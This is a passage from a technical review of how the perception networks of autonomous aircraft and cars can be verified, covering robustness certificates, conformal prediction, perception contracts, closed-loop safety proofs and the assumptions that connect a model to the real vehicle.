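Suppose the true box has corners (10, 10) and (30, 30), and the verifier shows that each predicted coordinate is within 2 pixels of the true one. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the shared area and the predicted area separately, then combines the smallest shared area, 256, with the largest predicted area, 576. This gives a lower bound on IoU of 256/(400 + 576 − 256) = 0.36, which fails. The bound is too low because no single predicted box has both areas. The exact method checks the extreme boxes and finds that the smallest one, from (12,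 12) to (28, 28), has the lowest IoU, 256/400 = 0.64, so the detector passes.

The network in this study has three convolutional layers, far fewer than a modern detector, and takes 256-by-256-pixel images. The 40 test images are synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. Cohen and colleagues consider independent changes of up to 0.002 to every pixel, brightness shifts of up to 0.02 and contrast changes of up to 10%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit is half a grey level for independent changes and about five grey levels for brightness.

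*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses a statistical method for the same task. Conformal prediction enlarges each predicted box by a margin learned from labelled images. With 99 such images, the team calculates how much each box would have to grow to contain its runway and uses the 90th smallest amount as the margin. For a new image from the same source, the enlarged box contains the runway with a probability of at least 90%. This holds only while the source stays the same, and it gives no guarantee for any particular image.

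### Brightness, contrast and a moving camera

Independent changes to every pixel are rare outdoors. A cloud darkens most of the image at once, which a verifier can represent by adding a single number b to every pixel. The first two-pixel network compares x₁ with x₂, so a brightness shift doesn't change its score unless a pixel reaches the limit of its range. A contrast change multiplies the difference between the pixels by a factor c. The score becomes 0.4c − 0.1, which stays positive until the image has lost three quarters of its contrast. However, independent changes of 0.1 are enough to change the network's decision.

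Airbus found the same ordering in a classifier for objects near a taxiing aircraft. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) describe the network in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. It has about 8,000 neurons and sorts grey images of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The researchers added an input layer that turns a brightness or contrast change into one adjustable number, then tested brightness shifts of up to 0.5, contrast changes of up to 90% and noise of up to 0.2. The network was considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. They consider this reassuring, because engineers can reduce some camera noise but cannot control the light.

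The checks were slow even for this small network. Proving robustness to a large change also proves it for every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small change also disproves robustness to every larger one. Elboher and colleagues used these facts to skip nearly 60% of the verifier runs. They still set time limits of more than six hours per query and 80 hours per image, and the analysis of noise and brightness timed out on 48 of 1,145 images.

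Geometric changes are harder to certify because they move edges. Rotating a 224-pixel image by one degree shifts points near the middle of each side by about two pixels. If a white line borders dark asphalt there, some pixel values change from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and a norm ball large enough to include the rotated image also includes images with almost anything along that edge. A verifier can instead divide the range of angles into small steps and calculate each pixel's lowest and highest values within each step. With 2,000 steps and 100 seconds per proof, verifying one image takes more than two days.

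The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how small such steps can be. It tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves forward or turns slightly, with ranges such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. At 13.4 m/s, the city car moves a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. The counterexamples may be images that no camera position produces, because the benchmark lets each pixel vary independently within its range.

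In another benchmark, a generative network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit and feeds them to the classifier. Six tools solved all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the distortions the generative network can produce.

### What lies outside the ball

The certificate does not prove that the network classified the original image correctly. If the network labels a photograph of a cyclist "road", a verifier may well prove that it gives every nearby image the same wrong label. Airbus's classifier was wrong on 197 of its 1,342 test images, and Elboher and colleagues ran the robustness checks only on the other 1,145. A team can rule out such errors on labelled test images, as the CIFAR-10 figures do, but the images a car sees while driving have no labels.

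Fog, glare and occlusion are far outside the balls that verifiers can handle. A common model of fog mixes each pixel with the grey of the air. If thin fog replaces 10% of the light from a dark coat at grey level 40 with light from air at level 220, the coat rises to 58. That change of 18 levels is nine times the 2/255 limit and more than twice the 8/255 limit. Glare can raise a pixel from 60 to 255. A child stepping out from behind a van changes thousands of pixel values by large amounts, and the network's answer should then change.

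A certificate for one video frame also does not cover the next. At ten frames a second, the city car moves 1.3 m between frames, so a stationary vehicle 45 m ahead grows by about 3% in the image. If it was 100 pixels wide, it is now 103, and the pixels along its edges have changed from the road's colour to the vehicle's.

Khlaaf and Ryan object to this kind of evidence in *Verification of the learned model*, their guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles. They argue that the size of the ball is arbitrary and that nobody can list all the future images around which the network ought to be stable. They consider it "unclear what assurances, if any" such an analysis provides. Only statistics can connect certificates for test images to future images. If 66% of 10,000 test images have a certificate, a new image from the same source has about a 66% chance of getting one, give or take a percentage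 point. This estimate depends on the same assumption as a test campaign, that the test images represent the road.

### Why some engineers still want certificates

The best argument for certificates is that they catch fragile networks that do well in ordinary tests. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks recognises 96% of German test signs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness claims about the whole group. Some claims allowed changes of 15 grey levels, so not every counterexample is alarming, but each is an image that engineers can inspect and use for retraining. Bensalem and colleagues would start formal verification only after less demanding searches have stopped finding errors. Airbus doesn't plan to put the taxiing classifier into its products, and it uses such analyses to help develop more robust versions.

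Certificates also give a learning-assurance argument a result that doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. Such an argument is the documented case that a team trained a network properly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects network verification to become one way of showing compliance, but notes that its scalability is limited. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) turn the closed-loop verification of a camera-guided landing into several questions about robustness to small pixel changes.

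A verifier can also run as a filter while the vehicle is moving, so there is no need to predict future images. Mitra and colleagues describe a taxiing system that checks the network around each new image and rejects inputs on which the network may behave incorrectly. With the first two-pixel network, an image with x₁ = 0.52 and x₂ = 0.42 scores 0.1 and would count as an obstacle. A change of 0.05 can push the score to −0.1, so the filter rejects the image and the vehicle has to rely on something else.

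Interval bounds take roughly as much computing as two ordinary runs of the network, so a filter can apply them to every frame. But in deep networks without special training, interval ranges grow so wide that the filter would reject nearly everything. Branch and bound is too slow to run on every frame. On several of the competition's image benchmarks, the tools had 100 seconds for each problem and still left some undecided. Even a filter that works passes any error the network makes with a comfortable margin. If a reflection on the taxiway produces x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the network reports a nonexistent obstacle with a score of 0.3, and the certificate for changes up to 0.05 is valid.

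## Proving closed-loop safety with a model in place of the camera

A certificate for one image shows that the network's answer is stable around that image, but not where the aircraft or car ends up after acting on it. To prove properties of the vehicle's path, formal verification researchers replace the camera, and usually the network too, with a simpler stand-in. For each true state of the vehicle, the stand-in gives a single image or estimate, a set of possible ones, or a probability for each. Together with the known controller and equations of motion, it forms a model of the whole loop, which a prover can search for any way to leave the safe states.

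Researchers have replaced the camera with models based on camera geometry, image-generating networks, counts of the perception network's mistakes, and perception contracts, which are the limits on the network's error described earlier. A small contract is easy to work out by hand.

### A contract worked by hand

Suppose a taxiing aircraft is x metres to the right of the centreline (negative x means left) and perception reports x + d, where d is the error. At each step the controller moves the aircraft back by half the reported distance, so its new position is

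x′ = x − 0.5(x + d) = 0.5x − 0.5d.

If the contract is |d| ≤ 2 m, then |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 1. An aircraft that starts 5 m out is at most 3.5 m out after one step, 2.75 m after two and 2.375 m after three, and the bound approaches 2 m. An aircraft already within 2 m stays there. So one that starts within 5 m never exceeds a 5 m limit. The 2 m bound can't be improved, because an error of −2 m at every step would hold the aircraft exactly 2 m to the right.

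The algebra proves that the loop stays safe for every estimate the contract allows (correctness). The argument also requires the real camera and network to keep to the contract (conformance), which the algebra cannot prove.

The 2 m contract is stricter than the 5 m limit requires. To keep |x′| within 5 m, the error may be as large as 10 − |x| in either direction. On the centreline, even a 10 m error is safe. At the 5 m limit, the error may be up to 5 m, so the estimate only has to avoid placing the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline. A real network is more likely to satisfy this looser contract, but it guarantees only that the aircraft stays within 5 m.

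Interval bounds can be too wide for positions, as they are for pixels. If x can be anything from −5 to 5 m, the estimate lies between −7 and 7 m and the correction between −3.5 and 3.5 m. Combining these ranges as if they were unrelated puts x′ between −8.5 and 8.5 m, so the proof fails. Splitting the positions into ten 1 m cells makes the proof work, much as branch and bound does for neurons. From the cell between 4 and 5 m, the correction is between 1 and 3.5 m, so the new position is between 0.5 and 4 m. Across all ten cells, the new position stays between −4 and 4 m.

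### Drawing the runway with geometry

Santa Cruz and Shoukry chose to study landing because a runway seen from the air is simple to draw. Their runway has two straight edges, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance fX/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. With their focal length of 400 mm, an edge 20 m to the side appears 8 mm from the centre when it is 1,000 m ahead, and 16 mm from the centre when it is 500 m ahead.

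Verifiers handle networks made of sums and the function max(0, ·), which cannot represent the division by Z exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway edges appear in the image, which moves the division into the change of coordinates. The rest of the camera model only determines whether a runway edge crosses a given pixel, which sums and max(0, ·) can compute exactly with 68 neurons per pixel for each edge. A 16 by 16 black-or-white image needs about 17,400 neurons per edge, all with weights set by hand. Connecting this network to the landing controller gives one network that turns a position into a control command.

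They then divide the possible positions into 16³ = 4,096 cells. For each cell, they calculate where the controller would take the aircraft from the cell's centre and add a margin for the other points in the cell. The margin depends on how much the command is allowed to vary within a cell. They increase this allowance step by step to find the largest value at which the model still satisfies its safety rule, and a verifier then checks that the real command varies no more than that. The check took 76 seconds per cell on average, or about 3.6 days for all the cells if checked one after another. Building and checking the table of moves took another 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each allowance tried.

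The result is much weaker than a proof of safe landing. The safety rule was to avoid one dangerous combination of distance, height and pitch, and the check covered two seconds of flight (20 steps of 0.1 seconds). The modelled aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s, always points towards the runway and changes only its pitch.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that other models used in place of the camera have only been tested on samples. Their model has no learned part, so it matches an ideal camera exactly. It covers the state s but leaves out almost all of the environment e, including cloud, wet asphalt and tyre marks over the paint. They acknowledge that it cannot include image noise and that the number of pixels limits its size. Mitra and colleagues describe a related method for road scenes built from triangles, which groups camera positions that produce identical images. It took about an hour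 on the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges.

### Generating the images with a network

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead learn a model of the camera from examples. They train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from the training images, while the discriminator learns to tell them apart. Their generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers for variation that these do not determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. It returns a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

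Connecting the generator to the network that steers the aircraft gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The proof then has three steps:

1. Katz and colleagues divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the furthest left and furthest right that any generated image could make the aircraft steer.
2. The equations of motion turn this range into a list of all the cells the aircraft could reach next.
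3. Working back from the cells beyond the runway edge, 10 m from the centreline, a program marks every cell that might lead there. The remaining cells are safe.

The unmarked cells cover the whole width of the runway for reasonably small heading errors. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also followed all starts on the runway with a heading within 10° of straight. After 16 seconds, the reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centreline, which the aircraft never leaves.

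The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so a poor generator can make the proof easier but less valuable. One of the team's generators produced only images of the gaps between the centreline dashes, which left fewer images to check. The team rejected it after measuring how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. Extreme values of the two extra numbers often produced strange artefacts, so the team also cut the range of those numbers from ±1 to ±0.8. This hardly changed the distances to the training images, but it means the team had seen early results before deciding which images the proof had to cover. An assessor should ask which images such a cut removed.

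Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) extends their approach from separate time steps to continuous motion and reports that there is still no established way to model the wide range of real images.

The ranges in such proofs also tend to widen with each step, as they did in the hand calculation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this widening by joining several steps of the loop into one larger network and bounding them together. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, and starting positions up to 9 m either side of the centreline, the two-step version proved the aircraft safe at 3 seconds, while the original method and a one-step version could not. One of the paper's controllers takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels,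 or 3,072 values, about 600 times fewer than in a modest photograph.

### Counting the network's mistakes

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave images out of the proof. They group the 11,108 labelled test images for TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing network, by the aircraft's true heading and count how often the network reported each heading in each group. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.

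| True heading | Images | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second matrix does the same for the sideways position, in five bands. The model of the loop then draws an estimate at each step according to these probabilities. The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all runs that break the 8 m position limit or the 35° heading limit.

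Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. The network reports the correct position band 84.2% of the time, a band to the right 14.8% of the time and a band to the left 1.0% of the time. Combined with the first row of the table, these rates mean the controller goes straight with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and turns left with probability 0.12. After an unnecessary right turn, the modelled aircraft is right of the centreline and pointing right. The controller then turns right again with probability 0.037, and in this coarse model a second right turn takes the heading past 35°. About 1% of runs therefore break the heading rule within two steps.

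Păsăreanu and colleagues reduce this risk with a run-time guard that checks the network's internal values, using patterns that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops or moves to a safe state. Of the test images, 82.1% pass. On those, the network reports the right heading 76% of the time, up from 70%. Repeating the hand calculation with the error rates for these images gives a risk of about 0.4%, less than half the risk without the guard.

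Because the method uses only the network's outputs, a larger network does not make the proof harder. PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. But the percentages are estimates from a finite sample, so they need a margin of error. Within a two-hour limit, it was possible to calculate a confidence interval for the final probability for only four steps. The intervals also leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data. The network did not mistake left for right in any of 2,101 images, but by the rule of three, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as about 1 in 700.

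A more serious weakness is that the model draws each error independently, although consecutive images often share a cause of error, such as worn paint. After one wrong turn, the chance of a second could therefore be much higher than 3.7%. The guard has the same problem. If the system may take ten images before giving up, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 30 million under the model, but the real chance would be far higher if the same puddle is in all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes representative images and conditions that stay the same over time, and they call relaxing this a challenge for future research.

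### Perception contracts for lane keeping and landing

Unlike confusion matrices, perception contracts don't assign probabilities to errors. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) builds them for two simulated vehicles, a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. The car uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512-by-256-pixel images.

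Each of their contracts has a centre and a size. They find the centre by fitting straight-line relations between the true values and the network's estimates. For example, if the estimates tend to be 80% of the true distance, the centre is also about 80% of it. The size is the largest that keeps the loop safe, like the 10 − |x| in the hand example. They then use CBMC, a tool that checks program code for rule violations, to confirm that the controller is safe for every estimate the contract allows.

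Their contracts are therefore correct by construction, but the network may not satisfy them. In some conditions, more than 90% of its estimates matched the contract, but in other parts of the state space the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues offer statistical evidence rather than trying to prove that the contract covers the network.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) start from the network's actual errors. One of their two systems uses a camera to land an aircraft, following a 3° slope from 2,300 m away, and the other flies a drone through a series of gates. In the landing system, a network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a conventional algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The researchers sample states and lighting conditions, fit the centre of the contract to the estimates, and choose a radius that includes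 a required share of them. The radius depends on the state, so the contract can be wide where perception is poor and narrow where it is good.

To be confident in that share, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, where ε is the acceptable gap between the measured share and the true one, and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 15,000. Even if every one of these samples lies inside the contract, the formula supports only a claim that at least 99% of estimates do. The formula is pessimistic in this case, since the rule of three would allow a claim of 1 violation in 5,000. Strictly, both calculations also need fresh samples that the team did not use to fit the contract.

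The proof covers a landing only if every estimate during it satisfies the contract. If 99% of estimates do and violations are independent, only about 37% of landings with 100 images would have no violations. The other 63% wouldn't necessarily be unsafe, but the proof would not cover them.

### Letting the proof choose the operating conditions

If a contract is too wide for the proof to succeed, a few difficult conditions may be responsible. Suppose the camera on the taxiing aircraft is wrong by up to 2.5 m under cloud, 3 m at noon and 7 m when the sun is low ahead. A contract covering all three conditions has to allow 7 m of error, so an aircraft steered by the rule in the hand example could settle 7 m from the centreline, beyond the 5 m limit. If the contract excludes low sun, it allows only 3 m of error, and the aircraft settles within 3 m of the centreline. Engineers can then add "no low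 sun ahead" to the ODD on the basis of the proof instead of guessing.

Li and colleagues automate this search. Their algorithm fits a contract to a wide range of states and conditions, tries to prove safety, and narrows the range whenever the proof fails. It ends with either a set of conditions in which the proof succeeds or a counterexample. For the landing system, they varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They proved a safe landing under the contract for some combinations, and found that a sun low on the horizon might make it unsafe. The range of safe sun angles depended on the brightness, so an ODD that sets separate limits for the two would include some unsafe combinations or exclude some safe ones.

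The algorithm is guaranteed to finish only if the fitted contract approaches the network's real behaviour as the range of conditions shrinks to a single one. Li and colleagues support this convergence with examples but do not prove it. The algorithm can exclude only conditions that someone thought to vary, so any condition missing from the simulator remains unexamined. As with any ODD narrowed after testing, the assessor should ask for new samples from inside the final boundary.

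### Correcting the estimate while the vehicle is moving

A contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, but a moving car has only the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses contracts in reverse. For each estimate, the method calculates the set of true states that could have produced it, and the car acts as if it were in the riskiest one. Under the 2 m contract, a reading of 3 m means the aircraft is between 1 and 5 m from the centreline, so the controller would treat it as 5 m out. If a car's reading of 30 m could come from any gap between 22 and 34 m, the car brakes as if the gap were 22 m.

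The test used a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With the true values in place of the learned perception's estimates, every run was safe. With the estimates, 45 runs ended in a collision or a lane departure, and only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those journeys by 2.8% on average.

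Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the calculated set always contains the true state and the riskiest state is ranked correctly. They learned the sets from about 5,000 recorded pairs of states and estimates. On test data, only 91.2% of the sets contained the true state, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to the sets that did not.

Their results suggest that the controller matters as well. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and none with another, although the roads and weather were the same. One controller may tolerate errors that would cause a crash with another, or it may steer the car into positions where perception works better. Either way, an assessor can't transfer evidence from one controller to another without repeating the analysis.

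### The four methods compared

| | Geometric camera | Generated images | Confusion matrix | Perception contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Katz and colleagues | Păsăreanu and colleagues | Hsieh and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
| Case | Landing | Taxiing | Taxiing | Lane keeping, corn rows, landing, drone racing |
| Images | 16 × 16, black or white | 8 × 16, grey | 360 × 200, colour | 512 × 256, colour, for lane keeping |
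| What the proof shows | The modelled aircraft avoids one unsafe region for 20 steps | The modelled aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states | The probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within a set number of steps | The vehicle is safe whenever all estimates keep to the contract |
| Main assumption | The real image looks like the ideal drawing | The generator can produce every image the camera will record | Errors are as common as in the test images and independent from step to step | The network keeps to the contract in every condition of use |
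| What could break it | Noise, weather, worn markings | An image unlike any generated one | One cause that misleads the network for several steps | A rare large error |

There is a trade-off between how many images a method covers and how large a network it can handle. The geometric and generative methods analyse the network's response to each modelled image, but only with tiny images. Confusion matrices and contracts treat the camera and network as a single black box, so they work with full-sized networks but depend entirely on sampled outputs.

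### Limits of scale and what the advocates leave out

The number of state variables limits the methods that divide the state space into cells. Two variables with 128 divisions each give 16,384 cells, and six give 4.4 trillion. Li and colleagues could analyse landing and drone flight, which have 6 and 12 variables, because their tools follow a set of starting states along the planned path instead of covering every state with a grid. These systems still involve only one aircraft and a fixed runway, or one drone and a fixed course. At a city junction, every other road user would add its own position and speed to the state.

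The researchers acknowledge limits to these proofs. Mitra and colleagues write that guarantees based on recorded data hold only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain (ODD). Most of the labelled data come from simulators, which may differ from the place where the vehicle will operate. Hsieh and colleagues write that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the camera, because its output depends on conditions that nobody can fully list. Peper and colleagues note that nobody had studied the earlier contract and probabilistic methods under visual conditions different from those used to build the model, and they combine proof with validation to address this gap.

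Aerospace companies have nevertheless taken an interest. According to Quanta Magazine, Sierra Nevada was testing contract-based guarantees in early 2024 for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft that year. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, said simulations had shown better alignment with the runway. He expected the hardest part to be working out how uncertain the estimates are, since "most errors happen when we do things that we think we know".

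Bounding the error is not enough for the city car's obstacle detector. If the network misses a cyclist, there is no estimated distance to compare with the true one, so a contract such as "within 2 m" doesn't cover the miss. The 17-frame rule, used as a contract on a sequence of images, would work better. But a proof that uses it must track how many misses have already occurred, and many of the methods Mitra and colleagues survey relate each estimate to a single image. They list models of perception over time as future work.

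## Checking whether the model matches the real world

The proof that the taxiing aircraft stays within 5 m of the centreline assumes that the real network meets its 2 m contract. Engineers need separate evidence that it does, and that the rest of the real aircraft behaves as modelled.

### Bridging assumptions

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from model to vehicle as a formula:

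(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The letter m stands for the model, x for the data and trained networks used to build it, w for the real system, and e for its operating conditions. The letter u stands for all four together. Ĝ is a guarantee about the model, G is the matching guarantee about the real vehicle, and A is the bridging assumption that connects them.

For the taxiing aircraft, Ĝ is "the modelled aircraft stays within 5 m", and A includes "the real network is never more than 2 m wrong". A prover works only with m and x, so it cannot establish A, which also refers to the real aircraft and the real weather. If A is false, the aircraft may still stay on the taxiway, but the proof no longer gives us a reason to expect it to.

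Even this small example needs several bridging assumptions.

| Assumption | How engineers could check it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is within 2 m of the true position | Images with a measured true position | Glare, worn paint, reflections |
| Each step moves the aircraft back by half the reported distance | Steering trials | Wet tyres, crosswind |
| A new estimate arrives before every step | Timing logs | An overloaded computer |
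| The aircraft starts within 5 m of the centreline | A position check before the system engages | Engaging during a turn |
| Conditions in service match those in the tests | Records of weather and light | The first winter |

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin also surveyed how researchers state such assumptions, extracting 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects, for 637 labels in total. About 54% of the labels concern the mathematical model, while sensing and perception together account for 8.5%. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind performance claims. Assumptions about neural networks were rare. Most papers treated a network as a general kind of function, and the few explicit assumptions usually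 concerned properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input.

These percentages are rough. The researchers labelled the assumptions by hand, and they acknowledge that their broad "abstraction" label may have absorbed some assumptions about perception. Their choice of papers also favours modelling over case studies of perception. Still, an assessor cannot test an assumption that nobody wrote down. In one surveyed paper, Yang and Ozay (2021) state theirs explicitly, proving a controller safe if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. Engineers can check recordings for this condition by counting, as they can for the 17-frame rule.

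### Why nobody can prove that a network keeps its contract

The 2 m contract requires that

|h(g(s, e)) − s| ≤ 2 m

for every sideways position s and every environment e in the ODD. The obstacle is the camera g, for which nobody has a formula. With a pinhole camera or an image generator in its place, the inequality may become provable, but engineers would still have to show that the replacement matches the real camera, which is the problem they started with.

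Researchers check the contract's error limit on a sample of images for which they have measured the true position. The measuring instrument must be more accurate than the network. If the limit is 2 m and the instrument can be off by 0.2 m, a measured error of 1.9 m could be a true error of 2.1 m, so the test should fail every image with a measured error above 1.8 m.

Suppose a team checks 10,000 images and finds no violation of the contract. By the rule of three, the violation rate is below 0.0003 per frame with 95% confidence. A one-minute taxi run at ten frames a second has 600 frames. By the union bound, the chance of at least one violation in a run is at most the sum of the chances for each frame, or 600 × 0.0003 = 0.18. The team therefore cannot rule out that the aircraft violates the contract in 18% of its runs.

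The union bound holds however the errors within a run are related, but the rule of three needs 10,000 independent frames, and frames from the same run are not independent. If the images come from 17 complete runs, the team should count runs instead. If all 17 are clean, they support a claim that fewer than about 16% of runs contain a violation. This is nearly the same figure as counting frames gives, and it only requires the runs to be independent of one another. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 1.8 million frames.

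An error that violates the contract does not necessarily take the aircraft off the taxiway. An aircraft within 2 m of the centreline stays on after a single error of 8 m, because its next position is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 m out. But three errors of 6 m in the same direction can take it off, moving it from 2 m to 4 m, 5 m and then 5.5 m. A wet patch that misleads the network for three frames can cause this. The share of runs that end off the taxiway is therefore probably much lower than 18%, though this calculation cannot show how much lower.

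### A guarantee with three levels

A fixed contract gives no guarantee for a run that breaks it. Peper and colleagues designed their method so that its guarantee weakens gradually as the model fits a new environment less well. Their result has three parts, and the table gives the values for their path-following task.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − α | Confidence that the model's ranges contain the true probabilities in the original environment | 95%, chosen by the team |
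| 1 − β | Lowest chance of a successful run that the ranges allow | 69% to 84%, depending on the start |
| 1 − γ | Degree of belief that a new environment also lies within the ranges | 65% to 78% with no change, 0% after a large change |

In one simulated task, an agent has to come within 2 units of a target on a 12-by-12 field without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. The researchers divided the field into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. If 20 of the 200 fall into one cell, the true probability of an estimate falling there could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, so the model uses that range instead of 10%.

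The level α is an ordinary statistical confidence in the data collection, whereas γ is a Bayesian quantity. The team starts by treating all possible error patterns in a tile as equally plausible, updates that belief with runs from the new environment, and calculates how much of the updated belief lies inside the ranges. An assessor should not combine α and γ into one percentage.

A smaller α widens the ranges, so a new environment is more likely to fit within them. But the worst case inside the ranges is also worse, so the guaranteed success rate falls. In one comparison, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98% but lowered the belief that the model fits from 46% to 41%.

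Peper and colleagues tested the method under changed conditions by adding a constant offset to the estimates. With offsets from 2.45 to 3 units, the agent's real success rate fell from 100% to between 3% and 51%, and 1 − γ was zero in all ten cases. Without an offset, 1 − γ was at least 65%, so the method separated the two groups perfectly. But every offset was larger than the target's 2-unit radius. The researchers left out all smaller offsets because they could not be certain whether those environments lay outside the model, yet a team could easily overlook small shifts. The test also involved no camera, and the researchers did not repeat it on their image-based task.

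The reported confidence, 1 − γ, is the median over the tiles, because tiles with few data points gave very low values. Half the tiles are therefore at or below that figure, and an agent crosses many tiles in one run. The theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method, so the 65% to 78% is useful as a warning signal but is not the theorem's confidence level. The published algorithm also divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the 576 tiles, so an assessor should ask whether the 95% applies to the whole model.

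### Bounding the error region by region

Conformal prediction, which the runway study used to enlarge its boxes, can also bound the errors over a whole run. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) observe in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that errors often depend on where the vehicle is. For example, a lidar may work well along a corridor but badly near a corner. A single bound for all positions would have to be large enough for the corner.

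Their procedure has four steps:

1. The team records complete runs with the true states and divides the state space into regions.
2. For each run, it notes the largest error in each region, which gives one number per run and region.
3. It sorts these numbers and takes one near the top as the region's bound. With 1,500 runs, seven regions and a total error allowance of 5%, this is the tenth largest.
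4. A reachability tool, which calculates every state the vehicle could get to, uses these bounds as the limits on the perception error.

Step 3 works because a new run's largest error in a region is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,501 values. The chance that it is among the top ten is 10/1,501, or 0.67%. Over seven regions these chances add up to 4.7%, so every error in the new run stays within its region's bound with at least 95% probability.

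The ranking argument needs exchangeability, which means the recorded runs and the new run would be just as likely to occur in any other order. This is weaker than independence, and it allows the errors within a run to be related in any way. Using one number per run also reduces the number of runs needed. A team that wanted a separate bound for each of the 600 frames in a taxi run would have to divide the 5% by 600 and record at least 11,999 runs to get any finite bound. With seven regions, 139 runs are enough.

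Geng and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one whose bounds vary with time instead of position. On a task where a car rocks itself out of a valley, the ranges of possible positions over 90 steps had a total width of 4.36 with the new method and 5.51 with the earlier method at its best. The new method took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the earlier one, and its total width was much worse, at 9.8, when it used only two regions. In 2,000 separate test runs on this task, 95.2% stayed within the new method's bounds, meeting its 95% target. On a modelled one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the area of the reachable states was almost the same (2.456 square metres with the new method and 2.469 with the earlier one), and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from 20.0 to 21.0 cm.

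The images in the valley task were blurred to imitate a change in conditions after the network's training, but the blur was the same in the runs that set the bounds and the runs that tested them. The experiment shows that the method can handle a network that performs badly, as long as the network performs equally badly during calibration and afterwards.

### When conditions change after calibration

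Exchangeability fails when the aircraft meets conditions absent from the recorded runs. If 20% of the runs in service take place in low sun, which never occurred during calibration, the 95% guarantee applies only to the other 80%, and the overall guarantee can fall to 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%.

A vehicle can also cause such a shift itself. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a filter for a simulated taxiing task in which a small robot stands in for the aircraft. For each image, the network returns a set of possible positions that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The filter permits only steering commands that are acceptable for every position in the set. The researchers could not prove that a permitted command is safe with that probability, because their calibration images came from a robot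 without the filter, and a robot with the filter steers differently and sees different views. They suggest collecting new images with the filter on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

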